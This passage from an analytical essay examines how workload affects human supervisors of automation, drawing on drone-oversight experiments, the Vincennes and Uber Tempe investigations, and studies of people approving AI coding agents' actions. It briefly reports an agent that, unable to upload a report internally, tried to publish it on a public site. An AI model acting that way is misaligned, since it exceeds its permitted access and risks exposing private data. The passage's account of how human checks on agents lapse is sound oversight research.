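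Support had a much clearer effect on how responsible the cadets felt. On a scale from −100 to 100, their average rating was 84 with the most basic support, 72 with the risk scale and 59 with the recommendations. The researchers also measured the cadets' sense of agency (the feeling of causing something by one's own action) indirectly, by asking them to estimate the time between their key press and a tone. People usually perceive the interval between a voluntary action and its effect as shorter than it is. Support did not significantly change the cadets' estimates. With more support, the cadets may have felt just as strongly that they caused the outcome but thought that the system shared the blame, or the ratings may partly reflect what they thought they ought to say.

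### Four seconds to decide

Salatino, Prével and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Time Constraints on Moral Decision-Making During Human-AI Interaction*, then varied time pressure by giving 36 cadets and officers either 15 or 4 seconds to decide whether to attack, with or without advice from an AI system. The scenarios now included civilians and infrastructure as well as allies. In some, one choice was clearly correct, while in others there were conflicting reasons for and against attacking.

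Participants attacked in 60 per cent of the moral trials. The paper reports no effect of time pressure on their choices, although its hypothesis was that people in a hurry would rely more on the AI. Participants felt slightly less responsible with 4 seconds than with 15 (71 against 73 on the same scale), and the drop was larger in moral trials (74 to 70). Advice from the AI lowered the responsibility rating from 75 to 69. These differences are statistically significant but small, and the ratings don't measure the quality of the decisions.

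If a participant did not respond in time, the next trial began automatically. The paper does not report how often this happened, although a missed decision is the failure that matters in supervision. Timeouts may have been common, since cadets in the earlier task took 4.6 seconds on average when allies were at risk, longer than the 4 seconds allowed here. If participants timed out mainly on the hardest dilemmas, the choices they made would look unaffected by time pressure even though it had prevented them from making others.

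In studies without a moral element, researchers can count errors because the tasks have correct answers. Salatino and colleagues cite an experiment in which people with 12 seconds to check an automated recommendation about uncrewed vehicles caught fewer errors than people with 25 seconds. In a luggage-screening experiment, time pressure also impaired performance, and people accepted many incorrect recommendations. Hurried operators would probably accept bad advice on moral questions too, but researchers would have to establish which advice was bad before they could count those errors.

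### Support that removes options

*Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger experiment on drone oversight, with 274 participants recruited online. They watched ten 40-second videos of a delivery drone in flight. About thirty seconds into each flight, a sound announced a critical situation, such as dangerous weather. Ten seconds later, the video stopped and participants had up to seven seconds to choose an action or reject them all. Depending on the group, an AI system left all six actions available, or only four, two or one. The correct action was always among them, except on the last flight, when the drone crashed whatever the participant did.

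People with one available action felt less responsible for a crash than people with two, four or six, and they chose correctly more often and faster. The other three groups did not differ from one another in felt responsibility or performance. Removing bad options therefore weakened felt responsibility and improved decisions only when it left a single action. Participants with one action could still reject it, but they rarely did (22 times in about 700 decisions).

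Faas and colleagues conclude that people felt responsible when they had a meaningful choice. People with several options also made more mistakes and so crashed more drones before the last flight, which may also explain why they felt more responsible. Nobody could have prevented the crash on the last flight, so felt responsibility is a poor guide to actual moral responsibility, and a design that raises it does not necessarily give the supervisor more control.

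The sound also alerted participants to the critical situation, so they did not have to notice it themselves. Events came every 40 seconds, too often for anyone to become underloaded. A crash could harm someone, but participants had to find the safe action, not weigh one value against another.

The AI's recommendations may matter as much as the number of options it leaves. *Influence of AI behavior on human moral decisions, agency, and responsibility* tested the effects of an AI's "moral behavior" on cadets in a battlefield task. Faas and colleagues cite it as evidence that such behaviour heavily influences what people do in morally challenging situations. They worry that supervisors who regard an AI as a moral agent will wrongly assume that its recommendations already take moral considerations into account. Operators who assume this have less reason to look for moral problems, however much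 time and attention they have.

### Unfairness as a signal

In the studies of triage and attack decisions, people received the moral problem as part of the task. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) instead applies signal detection theory to a supervisor who has to detect inaccurate and unfair outputs. Researchers can then ask whether a supervisor who lets unfair decisions through has low sensitivity to unfairness or a high criterion for objecting.

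The approach is promising for moral supervision in general because it connects moral events to the long tradition of research on rare signals. But unfairness often lies in a pattern of cases, with no fixed place on the screen. If a drone singles out a young man for profiling, the choice may look reasonable by itself, and the operator might see a problem only after noticing that the drone has ignored older people who behaved the same way. Having to remember earlier cases probably makes detection harder, as it does in vigilance tasks. An operator with eight feeds would have more cases to compare and less time to compare them.

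To use signal detection theory, researchers also need an independent judgment of whether each event was a signal. They can ask a panel of experts, or a single expert as van den Bosch and colleagues did, or they can use only cases on which nearly everyone agrees. Using only obvious cases makes the results easier to interpret, but it leaves out the ambiguous ones for which designers most want a human supervisor.

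### The missing experiment

None of these experiments varied a supervisor's load from too low to too high and counted the moral events that the supervisor missed. The closest evidence on noticing comes from 40 students who walked past a man in a doorway. For supervision, the closest evidence comes from tasks in which participants were alerted to every decision. *Change in Human (Moral) Decision-Making and Performance with Intelligent Machines* (2023), a literature review that has not been peer-reviewed, suggests that this gap exists partly because most research on moral dilemmas and autonomous systems has been about which values to give the machine, not how the machine affects human moral decisions.

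A suitable experiment could have people supervise recorded drone flights for two hours, with one, four or eight feeds. In each session, a drone would be about to film people in a situation that clearly called for privacy, and nothing would alert the participant. Each session would also include a non-moral event of the same size, duration and visibility, such as the appearance of a type of vehicle named in the instructions. If load reduced detection of both events equally, researchers could apply the existing evidence on vigilance and overload to moral events with much more confidence. If it reduced detection of the moral event more, they would know that recognizing a moral problem is an additional weak point.

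The experiment would have to record each step separately. Eye tracking could show whether participants looked at the people, and questions after the session could show whether they remembered them and had thought about their privacy. The timing of the intervention would show whether it fell within the window. To avoid imposing their own moral views, the experimenters could ask participants to judge short clips of similar scenes and count a miss only when a participant's own judgement called for intervention. Asking before the session would alert participants to what to look for, while asking afterwards would tempt them to defend what they had done, so it would be sensible to ask half before and half after.

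The number of moral events should be the same for every group. If each feed had its own events, people with eight feeds would see more of them and learn to expect them, which could improve their detection regardless of workload. For the same reason, each person should ideally see only one moral event, so the experiment needs many participants. In the drone model, operators with one drone dealt with 47 per cent of sensitive events in time and operators with four dealt with 70 per cent. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference that large at the usual 5 per cent significance level, researchers would need about 70 people per group. If the smaller change in criterion from the radar experiment is closer to the truth, the figures would be 72 and 70 per cent, and they would need about 8,000 per group.

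## Accident investigations and the question of blame

Investigators have reconstructed some failures almost second by second. In 1988 the American cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner during a gun battle. In 2018 an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, hit and killed a pedestrian while its operator was looking down. The ship's crew had too much to do and the car's operator had almost nothing to do, so the cases seem to illustrate overload and underload. The records only partly support this reading in either case, though they support it better for the ship than for the car.

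### Seven minutes aboard the *Vincennes*

On 3 July 1988 the USS *Vincennes* was firing on Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off for Dubai from Bandar Abbas, an airfield used by both airliners and fighters. The ship's crew mistook the Airbus for an F-14 fighter and shot it down, killing 290 people.

The US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) compares the crew's testimony with tapes from Aegis, their system for tracking aircraft and ships. Rear Admiral William Fogarty led the investigation. Distances below are in nautical miles and times are in GMT.

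| Time | What Aegis recorded | What the crew did |
|---|---|---|
| 06:47 | New aircraft over the runway, 47 miles away, at 900 feet | Labelled it "unknown, assumed enemy" |
| 06:50 | 34 miles away, at 6,160 feet | Reported a possible F-14 after one operator saw a military transponder signal |
| 06:51 | 29 miles away, at 7,000 feet | Told headquarters they meant to fire at 20 miles; one officer called out "possible COMAIR" (commercial aircraft) |
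| 06:52 | 20 miles away, at about 10,000 feet | Held fire and repeated their warnings |
| 06:53 | 16 miles away, at 11,230 feet | Reported to the captain that the aircraft was descending |
| 06:54:05 | About 12 miles away, above 12,000 feet | The captain turned the firing key |
| 06:54:43 | 8 miles away, at 13,500 feet | The first missile hit |

The aircraft climbed steadily from take-off until the missile struck it inside a civil air corridor. The officer who advised the captain on air threats had its altitude on the console directly in front of him but did not check it. He relied on a colleague who called out, whenever there was a gap in the talk on a crowded internal circuit, that the aircraft was descending and speeding up. The officer later testified that "data to me doesn't mean anything", because he had reacted to people he knew to be reliable.

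The crew partly recognised the moral question. The officer who called out "possible COMAIR" had watched the aircraft climb and jumped up to say so, and the captain raised a hand to acknowledge him. That left two to three minutes before the captain turned the key, several times the forty seconds in the earlier drone example. The officer had recognised what the climb might mean, but nobody followed it up.

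How much time the captain really had is less clear. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*, the investigators estimated that he made his decision about 3 minutes and 40 seconds after first becoming aware of a possible threat. General George Crist, who commanded US forces in the region and reviewed the findings, thought the captain really had less than a minute to decide, because he spent most of the earlier time on the gunboats and a jammed gun. To keep the other gun pointed at the boats, the ship turned so sharply at 30 knots that books and loose equipment fell off the desks in the operations room. The captain was also commanding two other ships and watching an Iranian patrol plane.

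### How much of it was overload?

Fogarty concluded that stress, "task fixation and unconscious distortion of data may have played a major role", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Clears Vincennes’ Crew*. Crist favoured a more specific explanation, "scenario fulfilment", in which someone who is sure what is happening rejects or misreads information that doesn't fit. The operator who reported the descent was certain he was tracking an F-14, and an attacking F-14 would descend.

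Overload might cause an operator to miss a number or confuse one aircraft with another, but it does not alone explain why several people remembered the altitude changing in the direction they feared. The explanation also has to include what the crew expected. They had good reason to fear an attack, because intelligence reports had warned of one over the Fourth of July weekend and Iran had moved F-14s to Bandar Abbas about a week earlier.

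The operator was also trying to relieve the captain's overload. He testified that he kept speaking up so that the people in command would not forget the aircraft while they dealt with the boats. His reports kept their attention on the aircraft, but the information he gave them was wrong.

Several other explanations compete with load:

- **Rules.** A standing directive told crews to label every aircraft coming out of Iran as an assumed enemy, and Crist ordered a correction. After an Iraqi attack on the USS *Stark* in 1987, commanders also had revised rules which stressed that they need not wait for someone to shoot first.
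- **Equipment.** The four large screens that the captain relied on could not show altitude in real time. The operator who saw the military signal had to move a range setting by hand to follow the airliner. He had set it on the airfield, so he may have picked up a different aircraft.
- **Staffing.** The captain had moved his best air-warfare officer to a new position, and an inexperienced officer took over the job of coordinating air defence. Crist thought that this removed a second check on what the operators reported. The tapes show the new coordinator pressing "engage" several times when the system was asking him to select a weapon.
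- **Pressure to act.** The captain believed that an attacker could soon fire on his ship. The aircraft was flying towards him and had not answered repeated warnings.

The senior officers who reviewed the inquiry disagreed about whether the crew's mistakes mattered. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, argued that the captain would have had to treat any "assumed hostile" aircraft on that course much as he would an F-14, and that the altitude reports were unlikely to have settled the issue. Crist thought the last report of a descent "may have been pivotal".

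If Crowe is right, the case is weaker evidence about overload than it first appears. A calmer crew that read every number correctly, working under the same rules, would still have faced an unidentified aircraft approaching from a military airfield during a battle. Crowe meant to defend the captain, but his defence attributes the deaths to the rules and the situation rather than to the crew's state of mind.

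The frigate USS *Sides*, about 18 miles away, tracked the same aircraft and offers a useful comparison. Its captain saw the aircraft at 11,000 feet and judged it no threat, and two of his crew recalled identifying it as a flight of pilgrims. The *Sides* was not in the gun battle, so the difference in judgment fits the overload explanation. But the aircraft was also not heading for the *Sides*, which the captain gave as one reason for his judgment. Good information did not always get through on the quieter ship either. The crew members who recalled the pilgrim flight said they had told their tactical officer, who did not remember hearing it.

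The *Vincennes* is also only partly a case of supervision. Aegis tracked the aircraft but could not tell an airliner from a fighter. People judged which it was and decided to fire. A drone operator who misses civilians lets a machine carry on, whereas the *Vincennes* captain gave an order. The case is therefore better evidence of how overload affects a team's judgement than of how people fail to stop an automated system.

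### Five seconds in Tempe

The Tempe car needed nobody's order. On the evening of 18 March 2018, a modified Volvo had been driving itself for about 19 minutes when a woman began to push a bicycle across a four-lane road away from any crosswalk. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, had data from the car's sensors and video of the operator's face. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) gives this sequence:

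| Seconds before impact | The car | The operator |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Driving at about 44 mph | Looked down at the centre console |
| 5.6 | Detected the pedestrian but classed her as a vehicle | Still looking down |
| 5.2 to 1.5 | Switched between "vehicle", "bicycle" and "other" | Still looking down |
| 1.2 | Calculated that a collision was imminent, and held off braking for a second | Looked up shortly afterwards |
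| 0.2 | Sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Driving at 39 mph | Turned the steering wheel |

The operator had a clear line of sight to the pedestrian at least 5.6 seconds before the crash. Tempe police estimated that the car could brake at an average of 0.92 g on that road, which would stop it from 43 mph in about 70 feet. To stop short of the pedestrian, the operator had to start braking about 1.1 seconds before impact at the latest. That left roughly four and a half seconds to see the pedestrian and react.

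This is longer than the average takeover time in the driving experiments, so an attentive operator could probably have reacted in time, as the NTSB also concluded. This operator looked up about one second before the collision. Even instant full braking would have been slightly too late to prevent it, though it would have reduced the impact speed.

Once the operator saw a person in the road, she had to brake or steer, and nobody had to weigh competing values. The case is therefore evidence about perceiving an event and acting in time, and it shows very little about recognising that an event is a moral one.

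### Underload, or a television show?

The operator's phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip. While the car was moving on public roads, she spent 34 per cent of the time looking towards the bottom of the console, where she had put the phone. She looked down 23 times in about the last three minutes. She told investigators that she had been attending to the tablet used for reporting events, but its records showed no interaction for the last 19 minutes.

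The NTSB found that the probable cause of the crash was the Uber operator's failure to monitor the road and the automated system because her phone distracted her. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of operators and lack of measures against complacency as contributing causes, and traced all three to an inadequate safety culture. It ruled out fatigue and did not include underload among its findings.

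The circumstances suggest underload. For those last 19 minutes, the tablet showed nothing that needed a response, and the car did all the driving. The operator had completed the same route 73 times with the automation engaged, so she had probably learned how little she had to do.

But the stream started at 9:16 p.m., a few minutes before the car reached a public road, so she did not turn to the phone out of boredom with that evening's drive. If underload played a part, it was probably because she had learned on earlier drives that she would have attention to spare.

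The NTSB called the Tempe operator's distraction "a typical effect of automation complacency". Unlike the participants in the complacency experiments, she chose her own competing task, watching a show, which her employer had forbidden. Complacency may explain why this seemed safe to her, but not fully why she wanted to do it.

Uber's staffing decision does not fit easily into either account. Until the autumn of 2017, a second person sat in the passenger seat and recorded unusual events on a laptop. Uber then simplified this job and gave it to the driver, which let the company run more cars. The NTSB found that losing the second person increased the demands on the remaining operator and removed a safeguard. An operator working alone could have more duties than before and still have nothing to do for 19 minutes, because the extra duties came up only occasionally. A second person could also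 have talked with the operator and seen the phone.

Design choices mattered at least as much as the operator's state. The software did not account for pedestrians crossing outside crosswalks. Each time it reclassified the woman, it discarded her previous positions, so it kept failing to predict that she would walk into the car's path. When it calculated that a collision was imminent, it delayed braking for one second to avoid reacting to false alarms, and it did not alert the operator during that second.

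Uber had also switched off the Volvo's collision warning and emergency braking while Uber's system was driving. Volvo simulated 20 variations of the pedestrian's movements and found that its emergency braking alone would have avoided a collision in 17 and slowed the car to below 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed perfect sensors, so the real number of avoided collisions might be lower. Still, Uber had relied on one person's attention to catch errors that equipment already in the car could probably have caught.

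### What reconstructions leave out

Investigators study cases that ended badly, so their reports are a poor guide to how often load causes harm. About 23.5 minutes before the crash, on the same stretch of road, the Tempe operator looked down for 26.5 seconds without a break. That was more than five times as long as her last glance down before the crash, and nothing happened. Probably nobody would have known about it without the crash.

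Uber kept few records of uneventful supervision, though its cars had driven that route about 50,000 times. Managers sometimes checked videos of the operators, but usually only after someone had reported a possible violation, and they kept records only when they found a violation. They caught 18 operators breaking the phone policy between April 2017 and February 2018. Since nobody recorded how many videos the managers watched, we can't tell from this number whether phone use was rare or widespread.

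Successful interventions are even harder to count. Uber's cars had been involved in 37 earlier crashes and incidents while driving themselves. In one of them, the operator took over to avoid an oncoming vehicle and hit a parked car, and the intervention is on record because of that collision. The day before the *Vincennes* fired, the USS *Halsey* warned away an Iranian F-14, but no inquiry reconstructed how busy the *Halsey*'s crew were.

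To find out whether overload causes wrong decisions, a researcher would need to count the overloaded crews that made wrong decisions and those that did not, then do the same for crews with a manageable load. An accident report provides one case for one of these four counts. Suppose 9 out of 10 crews that shot at the wrong target were overloaded. If 9 out of 10 crews that held their fire in similar battles were also overloaded, load would not explain the errors.

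Hindsight causes a different problem. Readers of the Aegis tapes know which of the many numbers in the operations room mattered, but the captain had to choose what to attend to without knowing that. Similarly, a police officer who drove the Tempe car back to the scene could see a colleague in dark clothes from 637 feet before the point of impact, but the officer was driving at 5 mph and looking for a pedestrian. The car's own video, by contrast, understates how far a driver could see. The woman appears in it only about two seconds before impact, but NTSB investigators who visited at the same hour could see much further.

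Memories can also be unreliable. Several of the *Vincennes* crew remembered an altitude of around 7,800 feet at or before the missile launch. On the tapes, the aircraft passed through that height only while climbing, minutes earlier, and again as it fell after the missiles hit. Some crew members may have remembered a real altitude but placed it at the wrong time. The internal circuit that carried the reports of a descent is not on the list of circuits the ship was recording, so investigators could not check exactly what was said or when.

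No one measured workload, either. The psychiatrist and the physiologist who studied the *Vincennes* crew arrived after the hearings had closed, and Fogarty wrote only that stress "may" have played a major role. Both reconstructions can establish the sequence of events. They show that the necessary information was available, that there was some time to use it, and at which step the response failed. This refutes the claim that trained people with good equipment will always notice such information in time.

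### Responsible for what one did not notice?

Findings about cognitive load can serve as an excuse for supervisors. Faas and colleagues, whose drone experiment measured how responsible people felt, write that moral responsibility typically requires that a person's actions helped bring about the outcome and that the person understood the situation well enough. A drone supervisor who never noticed civilians seems to fail the second condition. If the job made it impossible to notice them, blaming the supervisor for what the drone did next seems unfair.

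The excuse depends heavily on the word "impossible", but people can still detect many signals late in a long watch. An employer who knows that operators miss a quarter of events can be sure that some will be missed, even though an operator might have caught any particular one. The evidence about load therefore supports a complaint against the employer more clearly than it excuses the operator.

Most people also accept that someone can be to blame for not knowing. A driver who didn't see a red light is responsible because a reasonably careful driver would have seen it. By the same standard, an operator supervising an automated system is to blame for missing an event if a reasonably careful person would have noticed it in the same job, after as many hours and with as much else to do. If research on attention shows that most trained operators miss a certain kind of event after half an hour,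 missing it is not evidence of carelessness.

Crist and Crowe disagreed on this point. Crist faulted the officer who advised the *Vincennes* captain for not checking his own console, where a quick look would have shown the aircraft climbing. Crowe replied in effect that nobody in a battle can double-check every report, and that a commander must be able to rely on his team. Both claims are true, but Crist's seems stronger for this report, because it contradicted what a colleague had just called out and lives depended on it. But the officer was also the ship's main radio contact with headquarters, a duty the investigators recommended removing from his position. A careful officer with that extra duty might have made the same mistake.

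A person can also be responsible for getting into a state in which they cannot notice things. A drunk driver cannot use slow reactions as an excuse, and the Tempe operator's case is similar because she chose to start the television show. The *Vincennes* captain took his ship towards the gunboats at high speed, and during the fight it entered Iranian territorial waters. Those choices added to the load on his crew. However, this overload is much less blameworthy than the Tempe operator's distraction, because the captain had reasons to join the battle. One of the boats had fired on his helicopter, and his superiors had ordered him to the area and permitted him to engage.

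### Taking the job, and managing one's attention

One reply to the excuse is that supervisors know what the job involves, so they accept responsibility for it when they accept the pay and the title. Uber's operators had three weeks of training, during which they practised avoiding motorised pedestrian dummies, and they knew that phones were banned.

Accepting a job shows that a person knew what it required, but not that anyone could do it. Someone who agrees to watch a screen for eight hours without ever looking away takes on, at most, a duty to speak up once they find that they can't. The Tempe operator had also started training when two people shared the car. Her training switched to the solitary role in October 2017, so even a fully informed decision to join would not have covered the job she was doing when the crash occurred.

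A better basis for blame is what people can do about their own attention. They cannot decide that their mind will not wander for the next hour, but they can put their phone in a bag, keep their hands near the wheel, and ask for a break. A second operator in the same car might have done all this and still hit the same woman after their thoughts drifted to a family dinner for five seconds. The harm would be the same, but this operator would have done what they could, and it would be harsh to blame them as much as someone who had been glancing at a show for half an hour.

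This suggests that supervisors have a duty to manage their attention, but can meet it and still fail to notice something. The distinction helps with ordinary cases, but an employer would need to watch operators closely to apply it. Without the camera pointed at the driver's seat, the two operators' conduct would have looked the same.

The extent of an operator's duty also depends on what the job allows. Uber required a break after 4.5 hours of continuous driving and recommended one after every 2.5 hours. The Tempe crash happened 39 minutes into the drive, after the early drop in detection found in laboratory vigilance tasks. An operator could have followed every rule about breaks and still spent most of the shift noticing less. Operators could have asked for more breaks, but that is a lot to expect from employees when the employer has set the schedule.

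An underloaded operator is also more tempted to use a phone than a busy one, because it relieves the boredom of the job. The 18 operators whom Uber caught show that this operator was not the only one to give in, so the company could have predicted that some would. That makes Uber more responsible, but I would not say it makes her much less responsible, because she could have obeyed the ban on any given evening.

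### Does naming a human keep responsibility clear?

The case for making one person responsible is that otherwise nobody may be. Van der Waa and colleagues want humans to stay in control of morally sensitive decisions "and thus responsible" for them. In their surgical example, someone must answer for a failed operation, or there will be a "responsibility gap". A named supervisor gives victims someone to question, and knowing this may make the supervisor more careful.

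The word "thus" makes responsibility follow from control, and putting a name on a duty roster does not create control. Faas and colleagues warn that restricting what overseers can do may in extreme cases turn them into scapegoats. They also cite Sterz and colleagues, who argue that oversight based on "pseudo-choices" is neither effective nor morally responsible. The alert in Tempe came close to offering a pseudo-choice, because it came with only 0.2 seconds left to act. Even if the operator had been watching the road, she could have done almost nothing had she waited for the car's warning.

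A named person held every post on the *Vincennes*, but responsibility was still unclear. The captain relied on his air-warfare officer, who relied on the operators. Crowe found no culpable conduct aboard and argued that Iran bore the main responsibility. The Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Admits Error in Downing Iranian Jet, Clears Captain, Crew* reported that the inquiry faulted one officer for not adequately verifying what he told the captain. In a memorandum to Crist, however, the US Department of Defense said the one administrative censure he had reported should be withdrawn. The Los Angeles Times editorial *Tragedy Without Blame* objected that 290 people had died because of a mistake aboard the ship, whatever Iran's share of the responsibility.

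In Tempe, the only person in the car had no subordinate to rely on, and the NTSB's statement of probable cause begins with her. The NTSB does not assign legal fault, and US law bars the use of its reports in civil suits for damages. The agency evidently thought that preventing the next crash depended on changing the organisations around her, since all of its recommendations went to Uber, government bodies and an association of vehicle regulators. Someone who read only the probable cause could miss this and conclude that the main problem was one careless employee. Uber suspended her after the crash and laid her off when it closed its Tempe operation.

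The two views are compatible if people define the supervisor's responsibilities more precisely. A drone operator can be held responsible for putting the phone away, keeping up with the mission and reporting that eight feeds are too many. The employer can be held responsible for whether an operator who does all this would usually notice civilians in time. If the employer has never tested that, making the operator responsible for noticing them determines who will be blamed for a missed event, but it does not make the civilians safer.

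## Observation and surveys of supervisors at work

Accident reports leave out uneventful shifts, but employers and software companies can count some of what supervisors do on them, such as how often a doctor dismisses an alert or a programmer approves a command. They usually cannot count the events that the supervisor should have noticed. Without that count, they cannot tell whether a supervisor who almost never objects has stopped looking or is supervising a system that almost never goes wrong.

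### Drone crews, doctors and remote assistants

Much of the field evidence on drone crews concerns fatigue. *Fatigue in Pilots of Remotely Piloted Aircraft Before and After Shift Work Adjustment* (Tvaryanas and MacPherson, 2009) reports a survey of US Air Force pilots who worked rotating shifts. Fatigue was still common after their schedule changed. This is not evidence that the pilots had too little to do.

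Hospitals have better counts, because prescribing software records what a doctor does with each warning. In a 2006 review, *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, van der Sijs and colleagues found that clinicians overrode 49 to 96 per cent of drug alerts. Many of those overrides were probably correct, because the software often warns about drug combinations the doctor has already considered. Even a very high override rate therefore does not show that doctors ignore warnings that matter.

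Ancker and colleagues (2017) studied why clinicians dismiss alerts, using the records of 112 primary care clinicians. The likelihood of accepting a reminder fell by 30 per cent with each additional reminder in the same visit, but was unrelated to how many patients the clinician saw. Clinicians also did not gradually stop responding to newly introduced reminders. The results suggest that receiving too many alerts at once matters more than seeing many patients or growing used to a message. An operator whose drones flag every pedestrian might therefore dismiss more flags even when the shift is easy in other respects.

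Remote assistants for driverless cars are closer to the drone operator, since each serves several vehicles. In 2023 the robotaxi company Cruise said that it had about one assistant for every 15 to 20 cars, and that its cars were receiving assistance 2 to 4 per cent of the time. These figures imply that an assistant was busy between 30 per cent of the time (15 cars at 2 per cent) and 80 per cent (20 cars at 4 per cent). The low end is comfortable, but the high end is above the 70 per cent at which performance fell in several experiments. Cruise gave the figures in response to criticism that its cars depended heavily on people, so it had a reason to prefer low ones. The assistants also mostly waited for a car to ask for help, which spared them the hardest part of supervision.

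### What a 97 per cent approval rate means

The largest counts now come from people who supervise AI agents, programs that use an AI model to take actions such as running code or sending messages. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, used to ask users for permission before each action by default. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approved 97 per cent of these requests. Anthropic inferred that many users were approving them by reflex, and used the figure to justify replacing most requests with an automated check.

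The approval rate alone cannot support that inference. Suppose that 10 requests in 10,000 are dangerous. A careful user who rejects all 10, along with 290 harmless requests they don't want carried out, approves 97 per cent. So does a careless user who rejects 299 harmless requests but only one dangerous one. When dangerous requests are this rare, the approval rate depends almost entirely on how many harmless ones people reject.

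Anthropic also compares these requests with plans, which the agent presents before it starts a larger piece of work. Users reject 39 per cent of plans, so they do not approve everything they are shown. But a plan contains much more to disagree with than a command to list the files in a folder, and users may reject it because they prefer a different method. The gap between 3 and 39 per cent would therefore exist even if users read every command.

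Users may also have a sensible reason to stop reading commands: they have read and approved the agent's plan, and see the commands that follow as carrying it out. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) cites a study in which developers treated an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it would do. This saves effort as long as the agent keeps to the plan, but a user who has stopped reading commands will not see one that departs from it.

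Many users give agents permission in advance. By June 2026, about half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that lets the agent run certain commands without asking, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off. Advance permission is a form of prior control, but often a weak one, because most of the rules allow anything written in a general programming language such as Python, which in practice permits almost any action.

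### A planted danger

Anthropic had a research company hire 1,053 paid testers for a coding study of whether people catch dangerous requests. Partway through each session, the experimenters replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command, so they knew which request should be rejected. Only 143 testers (13.6 per cent) rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17 per cent when the command appeared early in a session and about 5 per cent when it appeared after 50 or more requests.

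This is much stronger evidence of inattention than the approval rate. Ordinary users reject 3 per cent of requests. If the testers rejected harmless commands about as often, then late in a session they were hardly more likely to reject a dangerous command than a harmless one. The comparison is rough because it involves two groups of people, and Anthropic gives no rejection rate for the testers' harmless requests. Without that rate, we also cannot tell whether the testers raised their criterion for rejecting a command or stopped reading.

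Like drivers in a simulator, the testers had nothing of their own at risk but knew that someone was evaluating them, so they may have been more or less careful than usual. The fall over the session resembles a vigilance decrement, but people who reach their fiftieth request may differ from those who met the dangerous request early, for instance by clicking faster. Anthropic had a commercial reason to show that manual approval works badly, although it published the design and the counts.

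A command that destroys other people's data is closer to a morally sensitive event than a double jump on a clock face. It was still an easy case, because the work stopped for the tester's decision and the danger was plain from the text. Anthropic describes a subtler case from its own offices, in which an agent that could not upload a report to an internal drive tried to publish it on a public site instead. Publishing it could be harmless or a serious breach of privacy, depending on what the report contained. Testers who missed an obvious danger would presumably have missed this one too.

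### From approving to interrupting

People can stop approving each action and still supervise. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that new users of Claude Code let it run without any approvals in about 20 per cent of sessions, while users with about 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40 per cent. Over the same range of experience, the share of turns in which the user interrupted the agent also rose, from 5 to about 9 per cent. (A turn runs from when the agent starts working to when it stops.) Anthropic concludes that experienced users are monitoring actively and stepping in when it matters.

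The data fit that reading, but they also fit less favourable ones. Someone who approves every action can stop the agent by refusing, so they have less need to interrupt. Experienced users may also set longer tasks, which leave more time for an interruption in each turn. Users also interrupt for different reasons. In Anthropic's sample, 32 per cent of interruptions supplied missing technical information or a correction, and 17 per cent occurred because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. An interruption shows that someone was looking at that moment, but it is weak evidence of whether they would notice an agent doing something harmful quickly and smoothly.

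Among Anthropic's own staff, the average number of interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. A reliable system is the better explanation for this drop, because the success rate does not depend on how often people objected. However, an agent can succeed at its assigned task and still cause harm along the way.

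Anthropic also examined individual actions by agents that other companies had built on its models. People appeared to be involved in 87 per cent of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67 per cent on the most complex ones. Anthropic suggests that approving each step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows. If so, people are less involved in the tasks where the agent's actions are hardest to follow. However, an AI model classified the actions, and it could not see any checks that a company carried out later.

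Those later checks may matter a lot. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026) reports observations of people who oversee agents in a computational biology laboratory, and describes three practices: auditing the work afterwards, monitoring it in real time, and steering it. A biologist who approves every step without reading may still audit the results carefully. An audit is adequate for a wrong calculation, which can be redone, but it comes too late if an agent has already sent patients' records to the wrong address.

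### Can an employer detect inattention?

Mitchell and colleagues call the habit of approving without looking "approval fatigue". Theirs is a position paper that draws on other people's research, and its main claim is that "oversight degrades the overseer". Besides planting errors, as Anthropic did, they propose several signs that an employer could look for:

- The time spent on each review falls while the approval rate stays the same, or does not rise when the agent's work gets more complicated.
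- The supervisor disagrees with the agent less and less.
- The supervisor does not ask for more information when the stakes go up.

Each of these measures is better than the approval rate alone, but the first two have innocent explanations, since reviewers get faster with practice and have less to disagree with if the agent improves. The third is harder to explain innocently, though a supervisor who already knows the case well has little to ask. Only the planted-error test has a known right answer. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that all such monitoring is workplace surveillance, and that people may change their behavior to score well. For example, an employee who knows that the company times reviews can leave a page open for two minutes without reading it.

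Developers sometimes train AI systems on people's approvals. Mitchell and colleagues argue that if tired supervisors approve whatever sounds confident, this training will favour confident-sounding summaries, which will make the next supervisor even less likely to be attentive. They present this feedback loop as a possibility and do not measure it.

Mitchell and colleagues' broader claim, that supervising an agent erodes the ability to supervise it, goes further than the approval data. A tester who misses a command after fifty requests has lost attention, and might recover it with rest. Losing the skill to recognise a bad command would take much longer, and rest would not restore it. Some of the evidence they cite for lasting effects comes from people who used AI to write essays rather than from people supervising agents. They also consider the objection that people will adapt to agents as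 they did to search engines. They answer that a search engine returns results for the user to judge, while an agent's user must follow a plan as it unfolds and authorise actions. Moving from approvals to interruptions is a kind of adaptation, but nobody has yet planted errors to test whether it works.

### Code review when the volume doubles

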